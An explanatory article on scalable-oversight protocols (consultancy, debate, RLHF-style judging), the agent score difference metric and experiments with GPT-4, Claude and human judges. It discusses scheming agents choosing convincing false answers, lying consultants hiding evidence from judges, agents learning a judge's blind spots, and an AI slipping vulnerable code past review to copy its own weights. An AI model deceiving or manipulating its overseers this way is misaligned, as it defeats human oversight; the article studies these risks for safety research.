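In *Open consultancy*, Roger proposes a stronger baseline, in which the agent chooses which answer to defend and the overseer adopts that answer. Let c_c be how convincing the agent can make the correct answer, and c_i how convincing it can make the incorrect one. An agent trained to convince will defend the correct answer whenever c_c is greater than c_i, even if it would prefer to deceive. Random consultancy beats chance only under the same condition, so Roger sees little reason to assign sides at random.

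The exceptions are questions on which the truth is no more convincing than the lie. If the two are equally convincing, a scheming agent can choose the false answer every time without being less likely to convince the judge, whereas random consultancy would be right half the time. Roger replies that an overseer who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

He also described cases in which open consultancy would beat debate. Suppose true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions vary for reasons the agent cannot predict. If true arguments score 0.2 points higher on average and the reaction to each argument has a standard deviation of 1, the truthful side wins a single debate only about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, the agent chooses its side but can't foresee these variations, so it gets the highest average reward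 by defending the truth every time.

Another case is a question that takes a long calculation to answer. An agent with an open role can calculate first and then choose its answer, but an agent with an assigned side can't safely calculate in front of the judge, since the result may contradict the answer it has to defend. Roger estimated a 70% chance that, with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, open consultancy would beat both random consultancy and debate on QuALITY, the collection of story questions that Michael and colleagues used. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, his estimate was 50%.

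A commenter on *Open consultancy* who had run debate experiments defended the random assignment. If an agent is already right 90% of the time, the judge can reach 90% by deferring to it, and the differences between protocols are hard to see. Starting from even odds makes it easier to measure how much information each protocol adds. The commenter also pointed out that in real debate training, the agent would choose which answer to defend, so open consultancy should be compared with open debate. Roger agreed that debate used as a reward signal has the benefits he had claimed for open consultancy.

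Khan, first author of the 2024 experiment with persuasive debaters, objected to comparing how convincing arguments are without specifying the protocol. He said he could write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge might accept either argument alone, but in a debate has to choose between them. The truth could therefore be more convincing than the lie in a debate but not in a consultancy, especially when the agent knows far more than the judge. Roger conceded that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable systems, but maintained that only experiments could show when, and for which tasks, the interaction between arguments starts to matter.

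Experiments that only prompt a model to choose its side can't settle this dispute. Their results depend on how honest and knowledgeable today's models already are, whereas Roger's argument concerns an agent that has learned to choose whatever convinces the judge. He raised this objection to the open-role results of Kenton and colleagues, which do not show whether an agent trained to convince would do best by defending the answer it believes. He thought that finding out would probably require training the models further.

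### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure the incentive itself. They run a protocol twice on the same question. In one run the agent defends the true answer, and p(true) is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run the agent defends the false answer, and p(false) is the probability the judge then gives to the false one. The agent score difference (ASD) is

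ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

The logarithms here are natural. If the agent's reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability, the ASD is the reward for telling the truth minus the reward for lying, so a positive ASD means the agent earns more reward by being honest.

If a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the agent defends it, and the false answer 0.6 when the agent defends that, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. If the judge must name one answer and always picks the one it considers likelier, it picks the true answer in the first run and the false one in the second. Under random consultancy it is therefore right half of the time, no better than chance, even though it rewards the agent more for defending the true answer. The credulous judge was 93% accurate, but its ASD is zero because it gives each answer the same probability when the agent defends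 it.

The bakery problem, where the true answer was 120 rolls and the false one 100, shows how the ASD and accuracy can diverge. Its probabilities are invented. The Brier column uses a different reward, explained below.

| Protocol | p(true) / p(false) | ASD with logarithms | ASD with Brier scores | Does the judge pick 120? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised judging | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.40 | In both runs |
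| RLHF-style judging | 0.85 / 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.36 | Only when the agent defends it |
| Consultancy | 0.9 / 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.23 | Only when the agent defends it |
| Debate | 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.39 | 1.20 | In both runs |

In this example, the judge's questions lower the ASD, because the lie gains more from them than the truth does.

In supervised judging, the judge has the same opinion in both runs, so p(false) equals 1 − p(true). The ASD is then the judge's prior log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the judge assigned to the true answer before any help. A better-informed judge therefore produces a higher ASD, and the agent's skill at arguing has no effect.

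Among the protocols in which the agent speaks, only simultaneous debate shares this property. Both runs contain a case for 120 and a case for 100, and neither side speaks first. Swapping the agent's side changes which debater counts as the agent but leaves the debate the same, apart from chance variation in what the models write. The two probabilities add up to one, and the ASD is positive exactly when the judge favours the truth.

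Sequential debate breaks this symmetry. If the agent always speaks first, the truth opens the debate in one run and answers the lie in the other. Suppose the last speaker easily sways the judge, who gives the truth a probability of 0.45 when the truth opens and the lie 0.10 when the lie opens. The ASD is log 4.5, or about 1.50, which is a strong incentive for honesty, even though the judge picks the wrong answer when the truth opens.

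### Logarithms, Brier scores and log-odds

The Brier score measures the squared error of a probability. As the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, a forecast of an event that either happens or doesn't needs only one number, while a forecast over several categories needs one for each. The score that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use, −2(1 − p)², is the second form with its sign reversed, and the 2 is there because the same error counts once for each answer. Scoring the two runs separately gives

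ASD = −2(1 − p(true))² + 2(1 − p(false))²

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, this is −0.08 + 0.32, or 0.24. In a footnote, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues simplify the Brier version to 2(p(true) − p(false)), which gives 0.4 for the same judge. The two formulas agree when the probabilities add up to one, as they do in supervised judging and simultaneous debate. In RLHF-style judging and consultancy they usually don't, and the simplified formula exaggerates the difference whenever the sum exceeds one. Sudhir and colleagues describe their calculation as the difference between the agent's scores in the two runs, which fits 0.24 better than 0.4, but the description alone doesn't show which formula their software used.

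The choice of scoring rule can change which protocol scores higher. In the bakery table, RLHF-style judging scores slightly higher than supervised judging under the logarithmic rule (0.44 to 0.41), but lower with separately scored Brier values (0.36 to 0.40). Under the simplified formula, it scores much higher (0.6 to 0.4). Small differences between protocols therefore mean little unless they appear under more than one scoring rule.

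The scale also matters when agents become more persuasive. Roger noted that in Khan and colleagues' data, consultants who defended the truth convinced the judge more often than those who lied, but the difference narrowed as the consultants improved. He expected the difference to widen in log-odds, which he considers the natural scale for rewarding an agent for being convincing. For example, suppose improvement raises the probability the judge assigns to the consultant's answer from 0.8 to 0.95 when the answer is true, and from 0.6 to 0.85 when it is false. The difference falls from 20 percentage points to 10, and the ASD with logarithms of probabilities falls from 0.29 to 0.11, but the difference in log-odds rises from 0.98 to 1.21. Whether the improvement makes honesty more attractive therefore depends on whether the agent's reward is the probability, its logarithm or the log-odds.

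### Expected agent score

The ASD measures how much more a protocol rewards truth than falsehood, but not how persuasive the agent is. To measure persuasiveness, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use the expected agent score, which is the average reward of an agent that chooses its own side and tends to choose the one with the higher reward. The parameter β sets the strength of this tendency, and they set it to 1.

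Researchers commonly model such choices with an exponential rule, under which the odds that the agent defends the truth are exp(β × ASD), where β is how strongly the agent responds to reward. If the rewards are log 0.8 for the truth and log 0.6 for the lie, and β is 1, the odds are 8 to 6. The agent tells the truth 57% of the time, and its expected score is 0.57 × (−0.22) + 0.43 × (−0.51), or about −0.35. If β were 10, it would tell the truth about 95% of the time. When the ASD is small and positive, an agent may therefore still lie often if it responds weakly to reward, but rarely if it responds strongly. Averaging the judge's score with the same weights gives the expected judge score, which estimates how well the judge would do against such an agent.

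An experimenter who tests several models as the agent can plot each model's ASD against its expected agent score and fit a line. An upward slope suggests that the advantage of truth grows as agents become more persuasive, and a downward slope suggests that it shrinks. But in simultaneous debate, the same probability determines both quantities. Under the exponential rule they rise together whenever the judge favours the truth, so part of an upward slope there results from how the two are calculated.

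### What an average can hide

Suppose debate gives an ASD of 1.39 on 95 questions and −1.39 on the other five. The average is about 1.25, which looks excellent, but a debater would still score higher by lying on those five questions.

How much this matters depends on whether the agent can tell which five they are. Roger gave an example in which the agent quotes from a large collection of texts to a judge who reads only Spanish. The judge is certain of the true answer when a Spanish quotation supports it, but gives each answer a probability of one half when the quotation is in another language. Almost none of the quotations are in Spanish, but the agent doesn't know about the judge's weakness, so it defends the truth everywhere in case the judge understands. If it found out that the judge reads only Spanish, it would have no reason to be honest about texts in other languages. An agent that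 trains on thousands of verdicts has many chances to discover such a weakness, so a good average from untrained models is limited reassurance.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the worst-case ASD in future work, since a single failure could cause serious harm. They give the example of vulnerable code that passes review and lets an AI system copy its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) out of its developer's control.

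A worst case is harder to estimate than an average. If lying scores higher than telling the truth on 3% of questions, a random sample of 100 will still miss all of them about one time in twenty. Chance also produces false alarms, since the lowest of 100 noisy scores will often look bad even if no question has a real problem. Experimenters would need to repeat the runs on the worst-scoring questions to distinguish real problems from noise. With Brier scores, the ASD on one question lies between −2 and 2, so even a complete reversal on one question out of 100 lowers the average by at most 0.04.

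### Measures that distinguish between mistakes

The ASD requires a true and a false answer to the same question, but proposer-critic debate often has only one solution, which the judge accepts or rejects. The judge's two possible mistakes affect training differently. Accepting a wrong solution rewards the agent for a false answer, while rejecting a correct one withholds the reward for a true answer.

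The **false positive rate** is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts. It can be high even when accuracy is good, as an invented set of 80 correct and 20 wrong solutions shows:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Judge who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 78 of 80 | 66 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
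| Accuracy | 84% | 84% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0 by convention |

The lenient and strict judges are equally accurate, but the strict judge would give an agent more incentive to produce correct solutions. If acceptance earns a reward of 1, the lenient judge gives correct solutions 0.975 on average and wrong ones 0.70. That is a difference of 0.275, compared with 0.725 for the strict judge. When each problem has only one solution, this difference is the closest counterpart to the ASD. However, the correct and wrong solutions belong to different problems, some of which may be easier to judge.

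**Macro-F1** gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and on wrong solutions, however many there are of each. For wrong solutions, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that were justified, and recall is the share of wrong solutions it rejected. The lenient judge rejected eight solutions, six of them wrong, so its precision is 0.75. It rejected six of the 20 wrong solutions, so its recall is 0.30. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.75 × 0.30 / (0.75 + 0.30) = 0.43. The same calculation for correct solutions gives 0.91, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.67.

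*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports macro-F1 because a protocol can change how readily the judge accepts a solution. Hearing only the proposer can make a judge more likely to agree, and this may not show up in accuracy. If most solutions are correct, agreeing more often may even raise accuracy.

The **Matthews correlation coefficient** is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 when every verdict is right, −1 when every verdict is wrong, and about 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. With A correct and B wrong solutions accepted, and C correct and D wrong solutions rejected, the formula is

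(A × D − B × C) / √((A + B)(A + C)(B + D)(C + D))

For the lenient judge, the coefficient is (78 × 6 − 14 × 2) / √(92 × 80 × 20 × 8), or 0.41. If a judge accepts everything, the denominator is zero, and researchers usually set the coefficient to 0.

**Performance gap recovered** expresses how much of the distance between a weak judge and a stronger standard a protocol closes:

(accuracy with the protocol − accuracy of the judge alone) / (stronger standard − accuracy of the judge alone)

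The standard may be the agent's own accuracy or, when the judge can't read the whole text, the accuracy of a judge who can. If the judge scores 60% alone and 75% after a debate, and the agent scores 90%, the debate has recovered half of the gap between the judge alone and the agent. This fraction is unstable when the gap is small. If the gap is two percentage points, for example, one extra correct answer in a hundred recovers half of it. In an open role, a judge who believes everything the agent says matches the agent's accuracy and recovers the whole gap, but gives the agent no incentive to be truthful.

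### Lying on instruction

In tests with assigned roles, the agent lies because the experimenter tells it to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues told their consultants that it didn't matter whether the answer was correct and that their only goal was to convince the judge. They told debaters to look for a reading of the question that would make the assigned answer right.

If the model lies badly when prompted to, p(false) will be too low and the ASD too high. An agent trained on the judge's verdicts would keep the lies that worked, including kinds that no prompt had suggested. It could also choose the false answer that the judge finds easiest to believe, instead of defending one fixed in advance. Training might improve true arguments as well, so we can't tell from the ASD of prompted models whether true or false arguments would gain more.

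With open roles, no one is told to lie, so most wrong answers are honest mistakes. A false positive rate computed from these answers measures how often the judge misses errors that no one was trying to hide.

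## What did the experiment with all four protocols find?

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested supervised judging, RLHF-style judging, consultancy and debate on the same questions with the same judge. Theirs appears to be the only experiment so far that covers all four. They presented it at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, mainly to demonstrate a software package for comparing oversight protocols, and they describe it as small. Debate gave agents the strongest incentive to tell the truth, as measured by the agent score difference (ASD), which is the reward for defending the true answer minus the reward for defending the false one. Its lead over a judge who heard from nobody was small, and consultancy came far behind the other three protocols.

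### The questions, the agents and the judge

The experiment used 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The five agents were built from three models, all released in 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku each ran with and without a calculator. DeepSeek-V3 ran only without one, because tool use through DeepSeek's interface was unreliable.

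Consultancy and debate each came in four versions, which varied in length (two or four turns) and speaking order. In consultancy, either the consultant or the judge spoke first. In debate, the two sides spoke either simultaneously or in sequence.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the false answers. Its instructions were to list errors an AI might plausibly make, draft at least three wrong solutions, rate their plausibility and polish the best one. Suggested errors included confusing "more" with "less" and subtracting two numbers in the wrong order. The model also had to remove any difference in style that would let a judge pick out the false solution without following the mathematics.

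The calculator was of little use because the errors were meant to be misunderstandings, not arithmetic mistakes. An honest agent could use it to confirm its own arithmetic, but its opponent's arithmetic would usually be correct too. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether better tools favor truthful answers.

The judge had to reply with only the symbol of one answer. Its probabilities presumably come from how likely the model was to produce each symbol. It could not work through the problem in writing, which was a particular handicap in supervised judging, where, unlike under the other protocols, it had no agent's working to read. A judge allowed to reason first might have done better alone, and debate's lead might have been smaller.

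### A small lead for debate

The table gives the results with Brier scores as rewards. The judge's score is an expected value, and the best possible score is 0. The slope shows how the ASD changes as agents become more persuasive.

| Protocol | ASD | Judge's score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised judging | 1.235 | −0.238 | none |
| RLHF-style judging | 1.229 | −0.341 | 12.1 |
| Consultancy, judge first, 2 turns | 0.367 | −0.545 | −1.7 |
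| Consultancy, judge first, 4 turns | 0.283 | −0.626 | −7.2 |
| Consultancy, consultant first, 2 turns | 0.348 | −0.562 | 6.8 |
| Consultancy, consultant first, 4 turns | 0.327 | −0.629 | 1.9 |
| Debate, sequential, 2 turns | 1.387 | −0.151 | 2.0 |
| Debate, sequential, 4 turns | 1.366 | −0.156 | 1.1 |
| Debate, simultaneous, 2 turns | 1.383 | −0.158 | 0.7 |
| Debate, simultaneous, 4 turns | 1.423 | −0.142 | 1.6 |

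In supervised judging and simultaneous debate, p(true) and p(false) add up to one, so the ASD equals 4p − 2, where p is the average probability the judge gave the true answer. Solving for p gives 0.81 for the judge alone, 0.85 after a simultaneous debate with two turns and 0.86 after one with four. Simultaneous debate therefore raised the probability by only four or five percentage points.

The other protocols have no such exact conversion. An ASD of about 0.35, typical of consultancy here, could come from a judge who gives the answer the agent defends 0.85 when it is true and 0.55 when it is false, or from a judge who gives 0.60 and 0.42.

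Debate's small lead may be due to chance. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give no margins of error in their table, but their figures for supervised judging allow a rough estimate. If the judge had given the true answer a probability of 0.81 on every problem, its score would have been about −0.07. The reported score is −0.238, so its probabilities must have varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. On some problems it must have favoured the false answer, so a lie would have earned more than the truth. With this much variation, another sample of 100 problems would typically give an ASD about 0.11 higher or lower.

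Debate's lead of 0.13 to 0.19 is not much larger than the estimated error. All the protocols used the same problems, so some of the variation between problems cancels out in a comparison, and the lead may be more reliable than the estimate suggests. Checking this would require the results for each problem. Consultancy's deficit of 0.87 to 0.95 is about eight times the estimated error, so the choice of problems is very unlikely to explain it.

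More turns made no clear difference to debate. Going from two turns to four lowered the ASD by 0.02 in sequential debate and raised it by 0.04 in simultaneous debate, but both changes were well within the estimated error. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest testing this again on harder problems, such as FrontierMath's research-level mathematics. Extra turns should help most when the debaters have a long argument to narrow down, but a grade-school problem has so few steps that both sides can set them all out in their opening arguments.

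### One argument or none

RLHF-style judging and supervised judging had nearly the same ASD, at 1.229 and 1.235 respectively. On this measure, letting the agent present a case barely changed its incentive to be honest.

The judge's own score was clearly worse after it read an argument, though, at −0.341 compared with −0.238. This score assumes an agent that chooses its own side and responds only moderately to reward. At an ASD of 1.229, the agent would lie about one time in four, and some of those lies would persuade a judge who would have been right alone. The judge's score would probably improve with an agent more responsive to reward. The two protocols may therefore be equally good for training an agent, but someone who only wants an answer from an agent like this would do better not to read its argument.

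### Why did consultancy do so badly?

In all four versions of consultancy, the judge scored below −0.5, the score it would get by giving both answers a probability of one half every time. It would have scored much higher by answering alone.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that asking questions makes the judge easier to manipulate. This is plausible, but if it were the main cause, longer questioning should lower the ASD further, and doubling the number of turns lowered it by only 0.08 when the judge spoke first and 0.02 when the consultant did. The drop from RLHF-style judging to consultancy was much larger, about 0.9, and appeared even in the shortest version.

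That version gives the most informative comparison with RLHF-style judging. When the judge speaks first and the exchange has two turns, the judge asks one question and the consultant answers it. The agent speaks once, as in RLHF-style judging, yet the ASD is 0.367 instead of 1.229. Either the single question caused nearly all of this drop, or something else differed between the two protocols.

The agents' prompts did differ. The RLHF-style agents had the debaters' prompt, which told them that an opponent would argue for the other answer, even though they had no opponent. An agent that expects a rebuttal may avoid claims that are easy to disprove, which would make its lies more cautious and perhaps less convincing. The consultants had a separate prompt, which told them only to convince the judge and added that their arguments did not have to be correct. This gave them more freedom to invent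 things.

The prompts also supplied different information. The debaters' template has a place for the question and a solution, while the consultants' template has the question, the conversation so far and the answer to defend. If only the debaters and RLHF-style agents received a full worked solution, they were better prepared than the consultants to argue for both true and false answers. Whether true or false answers would benefit more is hard to say.

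The judge's instructions for asking questions included a warning that the consultant might be dishonest, but its instructions for the final verdict did not repeat the warning.

The length of the argument is another possible cause. *When does debate help a weak judge?* compares judges who saw only a proposed solution with judges who also read the proposer's defence of it, without asking questions. On mathematics problems, reading the defence made judges worse for all three pairs of models. Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and wrong solutions, fell from 0.64 to 0.54, from 0.75 to 0.68 and from 0.63 to 0.54. Results on code and logic problems were mixed. So more one-sided argument can mislead a judge even when the judge asks no questions. But length can't explain the low ASD of the shortest consultancy, where the agent spoke only once.

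The main remaining explanations are the prompt and the judge's question, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect from judges' questions in preliminary tests, which is some evidence against the question being the cause, though their agents chose their own answers and weren't told to defend false ones. Running RLHF-style judging with the consultants' prompt, and consultancy with the debaters' prompt, would help separate the two and take little extra work. If the low ASD occurred only with the consultants' prompt, under either protocol, consultancy as a protocol would look much better than it does here.

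### Does truth gain as agents become more capable?

A large ASD would offer little reassurance if it shrank as agents improved. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore plotted each agent's ASD against its expected agent score, their measure of persuasiveness, and fitted a line for each version of each protocol. They conclude that the incentive to be truthful grows with capability under debate but not under consultancy.

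All four debate slopes are positive, from 0.7 to 2.0, but RLHF-style judging has the steepest upward slope, at 12.1. At face value, this would mean that stronger agents help truthful answers most when nobody can question or contradict the agents. The consultancy slopes run from −7.2 to 6.8. They are negative when the judge speaks first and positive when the consultant does, and it is hard to see why speaking order should reverse the effect of capability. If each slope were equally likely to be positive or negative, the signs of all four would line up with speaking order one time in eight.

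Each line is based on only five points, and four of those come from two models with and without a calculator. If the agents are about equally persuasive, small errors produce very steep slopes. For example, if the five expected agent scores span only 0.02, a chance difference of 0.1 in ASD between the least and most persuasive agents would give a slope of 5 or −5, depending on which agent had the higher ASD. In simultaneous debate, part of any upward slope also comes from the calculation itself. The debate slopes are consistent with one another, but a convincing trend would need many more agents with a much wider range of ability.

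### Would the result hold with other judges and harder questions?

The same three researchers, Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa, had already found a much smaller gap between debate and consultancy in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (2024). For that paper they also wrote false answers to 100 GSM8K problems, but they used four judge models and seven debaters and measured judge accuracy. Judges were only slightly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and debate did not consistently beat the judge alone. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

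An ASD as low as 0.3 would normally go with poor accuracy when the experimenter assigns the roles, so the two results are difficult to reconcile. The judges, the agents and the measure all changed between the experiments, and any of these changes could explain the discrepancy. Panickssery and colleagues also found some evidence that judges favour debaters similar to themselves, with the GPT-3.5 Turbo judge siding most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater. The 2025 experiment used a single judge, so it can't show how much its results depend on such preferences.

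No one seems to have repeated the four-way comparison or published further results from the benchmark since. Recchia and colleagues cite the work for its new metric and its criticism of random consultancy as a baseline. Elasky and colleagues came closest to a replication, but their versions of supervised judging and consultancy differ too much from the originals for a direct comparison.

GPT-4o mini served as a judge again, on much harder questions, in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study used expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The judge either answered alone, read a debate, or read two sets of arguments written independently of each other. In this last arrangement, called double consultancy, the judge sees both cases, as in a debate, but no rebuttals.

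GPT-4o mini chose the right answer 11% to 25% of the time on its own and 33% to 69% of the time after a debate, depending on the questions and the pair of advisers. It could have made much of this gain without any skill in judging arguments, because the advisers had narrowed the choice to two answers and a coin toss between them would be right half the time. With this judge, debate beat double consultancy in three of the six comparisons, by at most 3 percentage points, and lost the other three by 11 to 23 points. The two largest losses were on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three question sets, where the judge was right only about a third of the time after a debate, which is worse than a coin toss.

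Jiang and colleagues suggest that judges may struggle to follow a long exchange on very complex questions. On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini gave the true answer a probability of 0.81 before reading any arguments, so it could probably follow most of what the debaters wrote. Debate's small lead on GSM8K may not carry over to tasks the judge barely understands.

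## Does an opponent help a judge who cannot see the evidence?

On GSM8K, the judge could read everything relevant to the answer. Other experiments hide some or all of the evidence from the judge and let the agents quote it. Most of them use questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with the four possible answers cut to the true one and a tempting false one. These experiments began in 2022 with two null results. Debate did better in later ones, where judges could not open the story.

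### Two null results with the story open

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for assigned answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds per question and could search the whole story. They saw either the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with both sides' quotations and arguments.

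Accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with the quotations and 68–72% with quotations and arguments, depending on how the experimenters had picked the false answer. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not and may have slightly reduced accuracy. Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some because they found them too misleading.

The two sides had written independently, so nobody had answered the false argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added replies. One question asked what mattered most to an alien ship that had captured some people. The true answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the false one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the false answer quoted the ship's worry that its masters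 would be displeased if the captives arrived damaged, and called this typical of bounty hunters. The reply pointed out that the story mentions no bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

The 16 judges who did best in a trial group of 32 had up to five minutes per judgment. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the replies. None of these differences was statistically significant, even when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

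Judges in both experiments had the story open, so they could look up a quotation and read the text around it instead of trusting anyone. In the second experiment, even the judges who saw no arguments saw quotations from both sides. That experiment therefore tested whether arguments add anything to opposing evidence, which is a narrower question than whether an opponent helps.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

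Michael and colleagues gave the judge no access to the story. They also used only hard questions, which most people had answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story but everyone had answered correctly with unlimited time. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters, consultants and judges between February and August 2023. They completed 413 sessions, including some in which GPT-4 served as debater or consultant.

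With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, even though they saw less of the story in debates (3.5% of the text compared with 5.8%). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0.

Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. The software certified each quotation, so they could not alter one, but they could leave passages out. Michael and colleagues read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 under each protocol. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from the consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater overlooked important evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

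Michael and colleagues expect the typical consultancy failure to get worse as agents improve, because better liars hide evidence better. In debate, honest debaters should overlook less as they improve. However, they add that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that the dishonest debaters in their study may have missed strategies that work.

The judges' scores show how much harm the deception did. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so stopping at once and giving both answers even odds would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Judges questioning a human consultant therefore did worse on average than if they had given even odds at the start, because confident mistakes greatly lower a logarithmic score.

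The ten-point difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the calculation treats the sessions as independent even though the same people judged many of them. Michael and colleagues also didn't add consultancy until June, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed in that time.

When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges did no better with debate than with consultancy. They were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. The margin of error on that difference is about 12 points either way, so the data are still consistent with a ten-point advantage for debate. GPT-4 was also bad at lying. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the false answer and only 74% when it defended the true one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot, while judges always had some doubt about an honest consultant.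 It also debated poorly, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

### Model debaters who lie better

Khan and colleagues tried to make the models more persuasive. For their main agents, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds. Consultants could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so the judge read about the same amount under both protocols. In the final test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

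| Agents | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

With human judges, debate again led consultancy by ten points, this time with models arguing. Better lying probably explains only part of the change since GPT-4's failure. Debate already beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first trial run, which used the same long-context version of GPT-4 without picking the best of several arguments. Their prompts or judges may also have made a difference.

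Khan and colleagues also tested whether judges benefit from asking their own questions. In interactive sessions, the human judge questioned the agents. In static debates nobody asked questions, and in static consultancies GPT-4 Turbo asked them while the human judge only read the transcript. Human judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of consultancy. For consultancy, this shows only that it mattered little who asked the questions, because consultants were questioned in both formats. Model judges became more accurate as consultancies grew longer, up to six rounds. Honest and dishonest consultants both became less convincing, so Khan and colleagues suspect that further questioning made the judge less inclined to agree.

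The human judges' mistakes followed the same pattern as in the earlier experiment. They were wrong in 22% of consultancies, and in 74% of those cases they had failed to get the key evidence from a lying consultant. They were wrong in 12% of debates, and in 67% of those cases the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

Combining several verdicts improved accuracy more reliably in debate than in consultancy. Weighting up to six human verdicts by the judges' confidence raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Taking the majority of several votes by GPT-4 Turbo raised the model's accuracy by four percentage points in debates but lowered it slightly in consultancies. This suggests that its mistakes in consultancies were systematic, not random.

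### What happens as agents become more persuasive?

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying strength from four models and ranked them in a tournament by how often they convinced the judge. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

The fall in consultancy follows from how experimenters calculate accuracy when half of the consultants have to lie:

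accuracy = ½ × (share of honest consultants believed + share of lying consultants disbelieved)

If a judge believes 90% of honest consultants and 60% of liars, the judge's accuracy is 65%. If better writing raises these shares to 95% and 80%, accuracy falls to 57.5%. Liars had more to gain because honest consultants were already close to the maximum. This decline depends on the random assignment of sides, to which Roger objected.

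Debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with model judges also partly reflects how readily the judge agreed with consultants. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that the judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. A judge that accepted the answers of 94% of honest consultants and 86% of dishonest ones would match both that rate and the 54% accuracy in the table. In a debate, the same judge can't accept both sides' answers, so its tendency to agree does less damage. The ten-point lead with human judges is therefore a better guide to how much an opponent helps.

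Human judges also provide some evidence for the rise under debate. They became less accurate in debates when Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with two weaker models. But persuasiveness depended most on which model was arguing, and better models also find better evidence, so the result does not isolate skill at persuasion. The link between persuasiveness and accuracy weakened when a model whose preferences did not match the judge's picked the best arguments. Picking the best of 16 arguments is also weaker optimisation than training an agent on thousands of verdicts.

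### How verified quotations help

A lone consultant can use verified quotations to prove that a passage exists, but not that no contrary passage exists. If a consultant argues for the bounty hunters and never mentions that the masters want to examine the captives, the judge has no reason to ask about it and can't tell this consultant from an honest one who has left nothing out.

An opponent who has read the story knows about the missing passage and earns reward by quoting it. If the opponent quotes nothing, that is evidence that no contrary passage exists, because the opponent would have gained by quoting one. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why debaters could persuade the judge with fewer quotations than consultants.

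All of this depends on the quotations being verified. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge sessions in which the agents could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Without verified quotations, a debater can make up a story in which the false answer is true, and the judge can't tell which version is real. Even when quotations were available, being able to write freely helped the liar more than the honest side.

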